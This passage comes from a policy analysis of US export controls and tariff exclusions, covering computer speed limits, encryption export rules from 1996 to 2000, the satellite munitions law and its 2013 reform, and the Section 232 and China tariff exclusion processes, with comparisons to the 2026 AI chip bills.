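Commerce had not done a foreign availability study. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. Yet Commerce did not accept evidence from makers of chip-manufacturing equipment that foreign rivals were selling to restricted destinations. Commerce denied that the coalition's letter was the only reason for its review, noting that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. The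 Commerce and Defense officials who prepared the report confirmed to GAO that the letter prompted the formal effort.

The limit applied equally to every manufacturer, so an increase won by one helped all of them. This should have discouraged lobbying, since each company could benefit from the others' efforts, but the coalition let companies share the work. Its members could not all benefit equally, because only Unisys had a 32-chip Itanium server to sell. The immediate stakes were small, since Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and approved 15 of them.

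Most of the earlier increases in the limit are poor evidence of the industry's influence, because they would have been hard to avoid even without lobbying. A mass-market chip was rated at about 400 MTOPS in 1998 and about 6,100 in late 2000, so an unchanged limit would soon have covered ordinary office computers. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is better evidence, because officials relied on the industry's forecast for a product that had barely appeared.

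### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

Meanwhile, buyers had found that they could get around the limit without needing permission by linking ordinary computers into a cluster, which divides a calculation among them. By 1999, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded in December 2000 that a system of controls on individual machines could not work. That conclusion was hard to reconcile with GAO's objections to raising the limit, as the State Department in effect pointed out in 2002 when it argued that high-performance computing was already beyond control.

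GAO replied that clusters were harder to run than a single large machine and often slower, so the limit still hindered China's weapons designers. An October 2001 Defense Department study agreed that clusters did not match the performance of single large machines, but some of the department's own officials thought clusters had made the controls useless. The dispute was partly about the purpose of a control. A limit that only delays a weapons programme may still be worth keeping if it costs little, but the justifications Congress received never estimated the delay or the cost.

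MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single computer, because it ignored the time a processor spends waiting for data from memory. GAO collected several alternatives. One was to count processors, although engineers disagreed about what a processor was. Another, from Sandia National Laboratories, would have tied the limit to chips already in mass production, so the industry would not have had to lobby for each increase. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and an official objected that such a limit would have no basis in national security. A third was to tag exported computers and monitor them remotely, an idea that has returned in current proposals to track AI chips.

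The 1998 law made MTOPS hard to replace because Congress had written the law's limits in that measure. In December 2001 the United States told its Wassenaar partners that it could not support a European proposal to abolish the MTOPS limit, partly because of the law. By June 2006 BIS had nevertheless changed to weighted teraFLOPS, a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic that gives different weights to different kinds of processor. The law still required the president to justify the limit, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification again did not fully meet the law's requirements.

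## US limits on encryption exports, 1996 to 2000

While computer makers were asking for higher speed limits, software companies were fighting export limits on encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Clinton administration first exempted companies that promised to help the government read encrypted data. It then exempted sales to banks, insurers, hospitals, online shops and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and in January 2000 it exempted almost everyone.

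### Keys of 40 and 56 bits

An encryption key is a string of bits. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as long to find as a 40-bit key. In the late 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes with the help of nearly 100,000 PCs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At that speed, finding a 40-bit key would take about a second, and finding a 128-bit key would take up to 12 billion billion years.

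Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. A 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. Stronger products generally needed a State Department licence. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but few wanted to maintain two versions, so the export limit also weakened the software Americans bought.

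Products built only for banking transactions could already use keys of any length. The department also generally granted licences for stronger products to American-controlled firms abroad and to banks, stockbrokers and insurers. This licensing practice was informal. Even the technical conditions for 40-bit software appeared only in a State Department newsletter, so officials could change them without public comment.

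### The security agencies' case

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had ordered, gives the best public account of the case for the controls. Intelligence agencies searched large volumes of unencrypted foreign communications for the few messages that mattered. Encrypting most of this traffic, even with weak keys, would make the search vastly harder. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose this ability, and the controls delayed the loss. Through licensing, the government also learned in detail how new products worked.

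The case for export limits is stronger than it looked to critics, who pointed out that a terrorist could download strong encryption from the internet. The limits could not stop a careful spy, but they affected the encryption that millions of people used without thinking about it. Law enforcement officials made the same distinction when they conceded that strong products existed but argued that few people used them.

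The Council's committee nevertheless recommended that the government gradually relax the controls but not eliminate them. Its main proposal was close to a uniform rule. Any product with 56-bit keys would be easy to export, and officials would raise the limit periodically as technology improved. Stronger products could go to a list of approved companies that agreed to hand over decrypted data in response to lawful requests. Makers would give the government their technical specifications in confidence.

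The committee also thought that 56-bit encryption would be good enough for most uses for another decade. Only two years later, in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that it could be broken for less than $250,000. A uniform 56-bit limit would therefore have needed raising almost at once, much as the computer limits did.

### Relief in return for key recovery

The administration wanted companies to build in "key recovery", in which a third party held a spare key and would give it to investigators with legal authority. An earlier attempt, the Clipper chip of 1993, had failed to win over industry, partly because government agencies would have held the keys. Since the government did not restrict encryption at home, export controls offered a less direct way to promote key recovery.

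In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to Commerce's. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) implemented the order, effective 30 December. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for release after a seven-day review. After a review, companies could export key-recovery products of any strength to all but the seven countries under a virtual embargo for computers. They could export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they promised to build or market products with it.

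The bureau struck a separate bargain with each company for that last exemption. It judged the applicant's business plan, including research, marketing and how soon the company would name someone to hold the keys. It then decided every six months whether the company had kept to the plan. The bureau estimated that a plan took 40 hours to prepare and each progress report took eight. Some companies formed the Key Recovery Alliance in 1996 to work on the products, and several of its members later joined the campaign against the policy.

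The move to Commerce gave exporters less than they had hoped for. Commerce normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but the president ruled that out for encryption. He said that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not discuss the facts without revealing secrets. Six months earlier, the Council's committee had concluded that classified details were not essential to the debate. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances.

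Forty-five people and organisations commented on the rule. Many complained that Commerce was slower than the State Department because more agencies reviewed each application. An exporter with a licence for thirty countries had to submit a new application to add another. The bureau fixed that problem but did not change the main policy.

### From banks to online shops

The table gives the terms of the main exemptions that followed. The two 1998 rules are the Bureau of Export Administration's September and December notices, both titled *Encryption Items* (1998). "Listed countries" means about 45 countries that the bureau named.

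| Rule | Who could buy | Key length | Where | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 1998 | Banks and other financial institutions | Any | Listed countries | Financial business, including with customers |
| 31 December 1998 | Insurers | Any | Listed countries, and their branches elsewhere | The same |
| 31 December 1998 | Health and medical bodies | Any | Listed countries | No foreign drug makers, biochemical firms or military hospitals |
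| 31 December 1998 | Online merchants | Any | Listed countries | Buying and selling only; no arms makers or foreign governments |
| 31 December 1998 | Foreign subsidiaries of US firms | Any | All but the seven countries | Internal company use |
| 31 December 1998 | Anyone | 56 bits | All but the seven countries | Technical review first |
| 14 January 2000 | Anyone except governments | Any | All but the seven countries | Technical review first for most products |
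| 14 January 2000 | Anyone, for retail products | Any | All but the seven countries | Technical review first |

Banks had the easiest case to make because they obviously needed secrecy, the State Department had favoured them for years, and investigators could presumably obtain their records by court order. In May 1997 Commerce announced relief for products designed for financial transactions, and for general products that banks used among themselves if the maker agreed to develop a recoverable version. The September 1998 rule dropped that condition. The public comments give little indication of how hard banks had lobbied. The bureau recorded two requests about banking equipment, both only for confirmation that an old exemption still applied.

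Six days before the bank rule came out, Vice President Gore announced that other sectors would get similar terms, and officials explained the changes in the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President, Deputy Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1998). Insurers needed the smallest change, because the bureau only had to add them to its definition of a financial institution, and the State Department had already treated them as financial institutions in practice before 1996. Gore said insurers and health bodies needed stronger encryption to protect personal records. That argument applied equally to any organisation with private data about its customers, so it set a useful precedent for other sectors.

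Online merchants could cite the bank exemption to argue for their own. A bank could already use strong encryption with its customers, but a shopper's card number usually went to the shop first. The bureau limited the merchants' exemption to software connecting customers with a seller's computers and to programs specially designed for online transactions. Merchants could use the software to take airline bookings or check shipping schedules, but not for general messaging or joint engineering work. Because it covered only this software, the exemption was somewhat easier to enforce than the 2026 exemption for recommender systems, which covers general-purpose chips.

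The exemption for subsidiaries covered the most countries, and again built on existing State Department practice. The bureau also promised to look favourably on licences for "strategic partners" of American companies, such as joint ventures. A reporter at the briefing asked whether foreign companies with American subsidiaries would qualify too. Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch said this exemption would not cover them, though others might. In January 2000 the bureau invited such companies to apply for equivalent treatment.

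At the briefing, deputy chief of staff John Podesta thanked two industry groups, the Computer Systems Policy Project and Americans for Computer Privacy. More than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association, had formed the second group in March 1998. The official accounts do not record any hospital association or group of online shops asking for its own exemption. Software companies seem to have made most of the requests, citing their customers' needs.

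The exemptions bear on the free-rider effect because they were limited to buyers in certain sectors but treated all American sellers alike. Reinsch said eligibility depended on the customer, not on the nature of the American company. Any software maker could sell to an exempt bank, yet the companies still lobbied through a coalition, as computer makers did. The earlier key-recovery scheme had given each company a private reason to cooperate with the government, but it did not prevent the coalition either.

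Jim Steinberg, the deputy national security adviser, defended the sector-by-sector approach at the briefing, saying there was "no one-size-fits-all answer". The approach was a sensible way to balance interests, because a bank's payments mattered less to spies than a foreign ministry's messages, but it failed to settle the dispute. Companies welcomed the changes but immediately argued that 56-bit keys were already breakable and that everyone needed stronger ones.

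### Why the administration gave up the limit

On 16 September 1999, a year after Gore's announcement, the White House said it would allow exports of encryption of any strength to nearly all private buyers. Congress had been pressing for something similar. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, had reintroduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act that February. He counted 204 colleagues as co-sponsors (Goodlatte 1999, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*), and the number later reached 258, well over half the House. They included leaders of both parties, according to RCR Wireless' *Bill to Relax Export Restrictions Is Re-Introduced*.

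The SAFE bill would have barred the government from requiring key recovery and freed many products from licensing after a 15-day review. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a clause that would have required Commerce to allow strong encryption for all civilian buyers in any country where it already allowed certain financial encryption, with exceptions for military and terrorist uses. The exemption for banks would thus have become a basis for exports to other sectors.

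Five House committees approved conflicting versions of the bill, and those of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees would have strengthened the president's control over exports. The House never voted on it, and it had fewer co-sponsors than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. But the administration announced its new policy eight weeks after the last committees reported. Industry pressure for legislation subsided once the January 2000 rule was out, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000), while privacy groups kept campaigning. The timing suggests that the bill helped companies get most of what they wanted from it through regulation instead.

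The availability of foreign encryption was a weaker argument for loosening the controls than American companies claimed. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption, but these counts don't measure how many customers American companies had lost. The National Research Council had found in 1996 that foreigners still bought American software despite its weak encryption because they preferred its other features. In December 1998, the United States had also persuaded its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement to limit freely traded mass-market encryption to 64 bits. A think tank estimated that the controls would cost the economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, but the estimate included indirect effects and was too imprecise to settle the question.

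The better evidence concerned how easily encryption knowledge spread. In 1998 Network Associates, which owned the e-mail encryption program PGP, arranged for a Swiss company to develop its own version from a published book. American law restricted the export of the software but not the book. The Council had already made the general point that controls could slow the spread of products but not contain knowledge.

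That distinction between books and software also led to the court cases. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that his program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it was censorship. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The government won a rehearing, and the court withdrew the opinion two weeks after the White House announced its new policy. Two other challengers lost in the lower courts, but one of them, the law professor Peter Junger, won an appeal in April 2000.

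The government therefore faced a real risk of losing in court but never suffered a final defeat. The litigation probably explains the new rule's treatment of open-source encryption code better than its easing of controls on finished products such as web browsers, since few people would buy those to read the code. From January 2000, anyone could post open-source encryption code online without a review after e-mailing the bureau a copy or the web address. Commerce told Bernstein the next month that he could post his code.

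Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters in 1998 that his department wrote about 10 million paychecks a month and sent 95 per cent of its communications over public networks. The department therefore needed strong commercial encryption, even though its intelligence agencies wanted foreigners to have less of it. As commerce moved online, encryption also protected shoppers' card numbers, so each year more people outside the software industry had a reason to want it.

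Growing demand and the weakness of 56-bit keys would probably have ended the limit eventually, with or without sector exemptions. Lobbying and the SAFE bill better explain why it ended in 1999 and on terms the industry liked. The exemptions made the rest of the rule harder to defend, since a foreign manufacturer could ask why its trade secrets deserved less protection than an insurer's. They also did little to prolong the limit, as the bureau published the first general exemption for banks in September 1998 and absorbed it into an exemption for all private buyers less than 16 months later.

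### License Exception ENC

In December 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration collected the sector exemptions into a new licence exception called ENC. Its *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) widened ENC to all private buyers and abolished the list of countries. Companies still had to submit most products for a technical review, but could ship them to private buyers 30 days after filing a complete request unless the bureau objected. They also had to report some sales afterwards. The government could no longer delay strong encryption in general, but it kept the other benefit the Council had identified, which was detailed information about what companies were selling.

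Foreign governments were the main buyers still restricted. Exporters could sell them retail products without a licence but needed one for anything else, so the controls now fell mainly on the customers whose messages intelligence agencies most wanted to read. The definition of retail also became a new subject of dispute. The bureau classified products based on their functions, sales volume, distribution, ease of modification and need for support from the supplier. It had already broadened the retail category to include sales by post, telephone and the internet after companies and privacy groups criticised a draft.

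Companies also worried that the European Union would let its members trade encryption freely among themselves. The bureau promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage, and in October 2000 it stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers for 23 countries, including the EU's members. Foreign competition had become an accepted reason for relief, although the president had excluded it less than four years earlier.

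In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security abolished the exception for key-recovery products as obsolete. License Exception ENC is still in force, and exporters still have to classify their products and report to the bureau on some of them.

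## US satellite exports under a rule fixed by Congress, 1999 to 2014

In 1996, President Clinton moved export controls on both encryption and commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Congress reversed the satellite decision by law in 1998. From March 1999 every commercial satellite was legally a munition, however ordinary it was and whoever was buying it, and for the next 14 years no president had the power to change that. The State Department still judged licence applications one by one, so a company could get permission for a sale but could not get its satellite reclassified.

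### Two failed launches

American satellite makers used Chinese rockets because they were cheap. A Long March rocket carrying a Hughes satellite exploded in January 1995, and another carrying a Loral satellite exploded in February 1996. After the second failure, insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral led a committee of engineers from Hughes and other companies that reviewed the Chinese findings. According to Kan's *China* (2002), a chronology written for Congress, Loral later admitted that the committee gave the Chinese its report before consulting the State Department. The Defense Department thought the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault. Loral said the Chinese had already found the fault, a defective solder joint, and that no significant technology had been transferred.

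Advice about the rockets mattered because China uses the same boosters for its intercontinental missiles. In April 1998 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Journalists alleged that Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China over the department's strong opposition. They also noted that Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. The final law left out that ban and returned all satellite licensing to the State Department.

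The transfer was poorly suited to the offence. The satellites' export licences had never covered data about the rockets, according to Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The engineers therefore needed separate permission whichever department licensed the satellite. Officials could also block sales under the existing system. In February 1999, before the new law took effect, the administration blocked the sale of a Hughes satellite because officials feared that the Chinese military would use it. The Commerce Department had favoured the sale, but the Defense and State Departments objected.

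### What changed for an exporter

A separate section of the law, Public Law 105-261, covered the launches themselves. It required the Defense Department to monitor every stage of a foreign launch at the exporter's expense, and American engineers to get a licence before helping to investigate a crash. It exempted launches by members of NATO and other major allies. The section on classification had no such exemption, so a satellite sold to France was also classified as a munition.

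Clinton signed the act but said he "strongly opposed" the transfer. The White House reportedly worked with the satellite industry to draft an executive order that would keep a role for Commerce, perhaps including a right to appeal State's decisions. On 9 December 1998 the chairmen of six congressional committees warned the president not to contravene the law, and the following month the State Department reported that no order was needed. The precommitment effect requires a rule that a government cannot repeal by itself, and this rule met that condition from the start.

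The new system required exporters to ask permission earlier and more often. A company needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before holding technical discussions with a foreign customer or bidding. It also needed a licence to let a foreign engineer work on the product. The rules applied to American parts abroad too, so a European manufacturer that used one in its satellite needed US permission to send the satellite to another country. Chao (2009), who co-chaired a CSIS study of the space industry, told Congress that even a simple bolt was now classed as a munition, which people involved in drafting the law said they had not intended.

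Defenders of the transfer cited a June 2001 GAO report that found similar licensing times at the two departments. That was a fair point about single applications, but companies now had to file more of them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the average wait for technical assistance agreements rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006.

### Market share and the cost to small suppliers

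The Air Force laboratory's study is the most detailed account of what followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to 274 space companies and business units and verified 202 replies. The researchers combined the replies with launch records and industry revenue figures to compare the years before and after the change. Other estimates of the fall in market share were larger. They include one from CSIS, reported in Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006), and one from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, in its *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*.

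| What the share measures | Calculated by | US share before | US share after | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | Air Force study | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | 21 |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | Air Force study | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | 19 |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | Air Force study | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | 10 |
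| Commercial satellite manufacturing | Think tank | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) | 33 |
| Commercial satellites | Trade association | 73% (before the law) | 27% (after it) | 46 |

The third row is probably the best guide to competition for ordinary orders because it counts only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Most telephone and television companies were buying these large, expensive satellites. The second row also counts the dozens of small low-orbit satellites launched in the late 1990s for networks such as Iridium. American companies built most of those, which made the earlier US share look unusually high.

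Compliance costs fell most heavily on small suppliers. They came to about 1 per cent of foreign sales for the largest contractors and 6 to 8 per cent for makers of simpler parts and materials. In 2006 the large contractors had one export-control employee for every $16.6 million of foreign sales, while the small suppliers had one for every $1.3 million. Sixteen per cent of the companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

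The State Department refused only about 1 per cent of applications between 2003 and 2006. Companies nevertheless blamed the licensing process for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales, mainly because of delays. That equals about 17 per cent of their foreign sales in those years but only 1 per cent of their total revenue, most of which came from US customers. The companies supplied the figure themselves and had an interest in making it large, but it leaves out contracts for which they never competed.

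### Satellites without American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning that it contained no parts subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for munitions. Its main attraction was that a buyer could launch it on a Chinese rocket. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, the operator Eutelsat ordered a satellite without American components for a launch that China had offered at up to 40 per cent below Western bids. Alcatel's share of the market grew from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to US controls after the 1999 change.

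Controls meant to protect American technology also gave friendly countries a reason to avoid it. More than a third of the companies in the Air Force study reported that ITAR-free products had affected them. Some also said that the European Space Agency had told European manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for the development of competing parts.

### How much of the decline the rule caused

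The timing of the fall in market share weakens the argument that the law caused it. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Customers had therefore ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rule began, but the American share of revenue in those years had already fallen to 52 per cent, about half of the total 21-point fall. Hoffner adds that many of the satellites behind the high share of 1996 to 1998 dated from the early 1990s, when the State Department also licensed them.

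Figures for new orders avoid the delay, and they make the rule look more harmful. The Satellite Industry Association told members of Congress in 2001 that American companies had won 19 geostationary orders in 1997, or 76 per cent of the total, and 13 in 2000, or 45 per cent. But 1997 was a peak year, and with fewer than 30 orders a year in the market, a few contracts can change the share a lot.

Other events in this period may also have affected American satellite exports. The telecommunications bubble burst in the early 2000s, Iridium and its rival Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned satellite network. The Air Force researchers noted that European governments invested directly in their manufacturers' commercial satellites. European companies introduced three new basic models in five years, while American companies had introduced none since 1999.

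Hoffner's best evidence is the recovery in American market share. In 2011 William Reinsch, who had been Clinton's export control chief at Commerce, called the lost share "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*. By 2013 the American share of manufacturing revenue was 69 per cent, higher than before the law, though satellites were still classified as munitions. The ITAR-free satellites had almost disappeared. The State Department had found that the most successful model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained American parts all along, for which suppliers such as Aeroflex had neglected to get licences.

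So the rule did not drive American manufacturers out of the market. It may still have reduced their share, as Hoffner accepts, and a recovery among large manufacturers is weak evidence about a supplier that had stopped exporting. The CSIS study group, whose members included industry executives and former officials, concluded in 2008 that the controls had encouraged some foreign competitors. It used the same survey as the Air Force study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings. Another of its co-chairs, Young (2009), told Congress that foreign space programmes would eventually have expanded without the controls, but that the controls had sped them up. This more modest claim fits the evidence better than the trade association's figure of a 46-point fall.

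The studies contain much less about whether the rule slowed China's missile programme, which was its purpose. Chao thought the rule might have delayed foreign space programmes or made them more expensive, but had not stopped them.

### Fourteen years of lobbying

Satellite companies opposed the transfer from 1998, and bills to reverse it or loosen the controls failed in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Every manufacturer stood to benefit from reform, so each had reason to leave the lobbying to others, but their trade associations did much of it. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). None of the studies measured what the campaign cost. The case is therefore better evidence of how long a law can last despite lobbying than of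 how much lobbying a uniform rule attracts. Clinton and Bush raised the computer limit seven times in a shorter period, on their own authority.

The debate changed in April 2012, when the Departments of Defense and State recommended letting the president decide again whether satellites belonged on the munitions list. Congress had asked them to assess the risk of taking satellites off the list. Their report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, found that communications satellites without classified components, and less capable satellites for observing the Earth, were neither unique to the American military nor critical to national security. Satellites were also the only products with civilian uses that the law required officials to treat as munitions.

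The report acknowledged that a country with little experience in space could use such satellites for basic military communications, surveillance or jamming. The departments argued that Commerce's controls were enough to manage this risk, and that the existing law wasted effort. The law made American companies pay for security in Russia around a table built to hold a satellite, even after the satellite had been removed. But it did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket.

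A month later the House added a reform based on a proposal by Howard Berman, a California Democrat, to the defence bill for fiscal year 2013. The Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat sponsored the reform. The Senate's bill had no such provision, but negotiators accepted the House's in December, and President Obama signed the law on 2 January 2013.

The reformers had also given up on easing exports to China. In 2010 Mike Gold, an executive at Bigelow Aerospace, said that they would have to take China "completely off the table". This concession was probably necessary, but it was not sufficient. In 2001 a House committee had approved a version that kept satellites bound for Chinese launches under the State Department, and it never became law. The reformers now had the Defense Department's support, which the earlier attempts had lacked.

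The State Department published its new list in May 2014, and most of it took effect on 10 November. Ordinary communications satellites, Earth-observation satellites below set performance levels, and their parts moved to the Commerce Department's control. Military satellites and the most capable Earth-observation satellites stayed on the munitions list. The State Department asked for more comments on the performance levels, and the Satellite Industry Association responded, so the industry was soon arguing over thresholds, as computer makers had.

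The 2013 law forbade exports of the released satellites and parts to China, North Korea and countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. It also barred launching them from those countries or on their governments' rockets. The president could waive the ban case by case, but SpaceNews reported in December 2012 that no president had sought such a waiver since 1998. The ban on China covers even a trivial American part inside a foreign satellite, so a European company that wanted to launch from China had as much reason as before to avoid American components.

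### The satellite law in the 2026 debate on chips

In November 2026 Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 measure, cited it in Townhall to argue against the three chip bills in the new defence package. He wrote that the satellite restrictions had led foreign manufacturers to build a supply chain without the United States, and that Congress took nearly 15 years to correct them because they were set by statute. He sees the same thing beginning with Huawei, which he says shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

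Tiahrt is right that statutes are hard to change. Officials could not release ordinary satellites even after their own experts had judged them safe, and a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips could also outlast its justification. Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block such sales for at least 18 months, which suggests a smaller risk if Congress lets the ban expire.

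The comparison is weaker on the harm to sales. The satellite law covered allies, who bought 73 per cent of the American space industry's exports between 2003 and 2007, and the resentment that led to ITAR-free products came largely from Europe. The AI OVERWATCH Act is aimed at China and a few other countries, and its original text included a faster route for exports to allies. Tiahrt does not mention that when Congress reformed the satellite rules, it freed trade with allies and kept the bar on China. He also treats the damage to American satellite makers as settled, although their market share had recovered before the reform took effect.

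Satellites and AI chips also differ in foreign availability. European companies could already build satellites comparable to the ones Congress restricted, whereas IFP did not expect Huawei to match Nvidia's H200 before late 2027. Huawei's sales figures count processors but don't measure how powerful they are. Some of those sales may also have resulted from Beijing reportedly telling Chinese companies to avoid the H200 unless they needed it.

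The closest parallel is the MATCH Act, which presses allied countries to stop selling China advanced chipmaking tools and threatens wider American controls if they refuse. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker facing those controls would have the same reason Alcatel had to replace its American parts, if it could find substitutes.

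## Exclusions from US tariffs since 2018

The computer and satellite cases involved only a few general decisions, too few to measure what lobbying achieves. US tariffs provide far more data. Between March 2018 and January 2020, American companies filed almost 160,000 requests for exclusions, the official term for exemptions of particular imports from new tariffs. Officials published the requests and most of the decisions, and donation and lobbying records show which applicants had political connections.

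### Steel and aluminium

In March 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He also let the Commerce Department exclude products that American producers could not supply. BIS, the Commerce agency that licenses chip exports, ran the exclusion process in four steps.

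1. A company that used the metal in the United States filed a request for a single product. It had to give the dimensions, chemical composition and other properties, and the quantity it needed for a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Steel Imports*.
2. BIS checked that the request was complete and posted it online.
3. American steel and aluminium producers could object that they were able to supply the product. The applicant could reply, and the objector could answer the reply.
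4. Another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, recommended a decision where a producer had objected, and BIS made the final one.

BIS granted an exclusion only to the company that had asked, so a rival importing identical steel had to file its own request.

According to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), BIS received more than 106,000 exclusion requests by November 2019 and rejected over 19,000 of them for missing or incorrect information. GAO put the approval rate at two-thirds. Commerce missed its own deadlines on about three-quarters of the requests and took more than a year to decide 841 of them. It could have decided requests on national security grounds but never had, although national security was the legal basis for the tariffs.

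Requests that drew an objection usually failed. In early data from the Mercatus Center's *Investigating Product Exclusion Requests for Section 232 Tariffs*, BIS had approved 59 per cent of steel requests without an objection and 13 per cent of those with one. For aluminium the figures were 57 and 9 per cent. Three aluminium producers filed 53 per cent of the objections, which covered 79 per cent of the quantity in dispute. Williams (2020), in *Mercatus Study*, reported that by January 2020 Commerce had refused or not yet decided nearly every request that drew an objection. Objecting cost a producer little, and if the objection succeeded, the producer's customers had to pay the tariff or buy American metal.

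The same producers also had informal access to officials. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) describes three problems:

- BIS reconsidered several approvals because an objector asked, although the regulations allowed no appeals. The inspectors found no evidence that BIS reversed any of them.
- BIS changed a criterion for screening requests within days of hearing from an objector. The inspectors found no sign that applicants knew about the conversation, and expected the change to lead to more rejections.
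- Officials had more than 100 meetings and telephone calls with interested parties between March 2018 and March 2019, and kept no official record of the subjects discussed at any of them.

The inspectors called this only an appearance of improper influence. Without records, nobody could establish whether a conversation had changed a decision. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's final audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), concluded that Commerce had also relied on incomplete and inaccurate information.

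In 2020 Commerce tried to reduce its workload by creating general exclusions, which any importer of certain products could use without applying, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021). That December it also began requiring applicants to certify that they expected to use the full quantity they requested. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small share of the quantities BIS had approved. Companies had little reason to limit their requests, so they asked for far more than they needed, and the surplus requests delayed everyone else's.

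### Goods from China

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handles trade negotiations for the president, ran a separate process for the tariffs on Chinese goods. From July 2018 the administration imposed these tariffs on four successive lists of products, eventually at 25 per cent on the first three lists and 7.5 per cent on the fourth. Importers, trade associations and other interested parties could apply, and anyone could file a comment for or against a request. Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, lists what an applicant had to show:

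- The product was available only from China.
- The tariff would cause severe economic harm to American interests.
- The product was not strategically important to Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan for high-technology industry.
- An exclusion would not undermine the purpose of the tariffs.
- Customs officers would be able to recognise the product from its description.

No single criterion was decisive. USTR's analysts reviewed the request, and Customs and other agencies checked whether an exclusion would be workable at the border. USTR then published its decision, and applicants could not appeal it. An exclusion normally lasted a year and applied retroactively from the start of the tariff. Unlike a steel exclusion, it covered every importer of the product.

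Yan's figures show how the approval rate changed from list to list.

| Tariff list | Requests | Approved | Approved, where the applicant had lobbied on these tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,813 | 32.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 2,869 | 37.4% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 30,283 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 8,780 | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| All | 52,745 | 12.9% | 22.4% |

The approval rate fell sharply for the third tariff list, which drew more than ten times as many requests as the second. Yan attributes this to the workload and to tighter political oversight. A small staff had to judge tens of thousands of products, often using only what applicants told them.

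Companies that reported lobbying on these tariffs filed about 9 per cent of the requests and received about 16 per cent of the approvals. The free-rider effect may help explain why so few lobbied, since an exclusion won by one company also applied to its competitors. But the products were often defined so narrowly that one company may have been the only importer, and many small firms would not have hired a lobbyist anyway.

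### Whether donors did better

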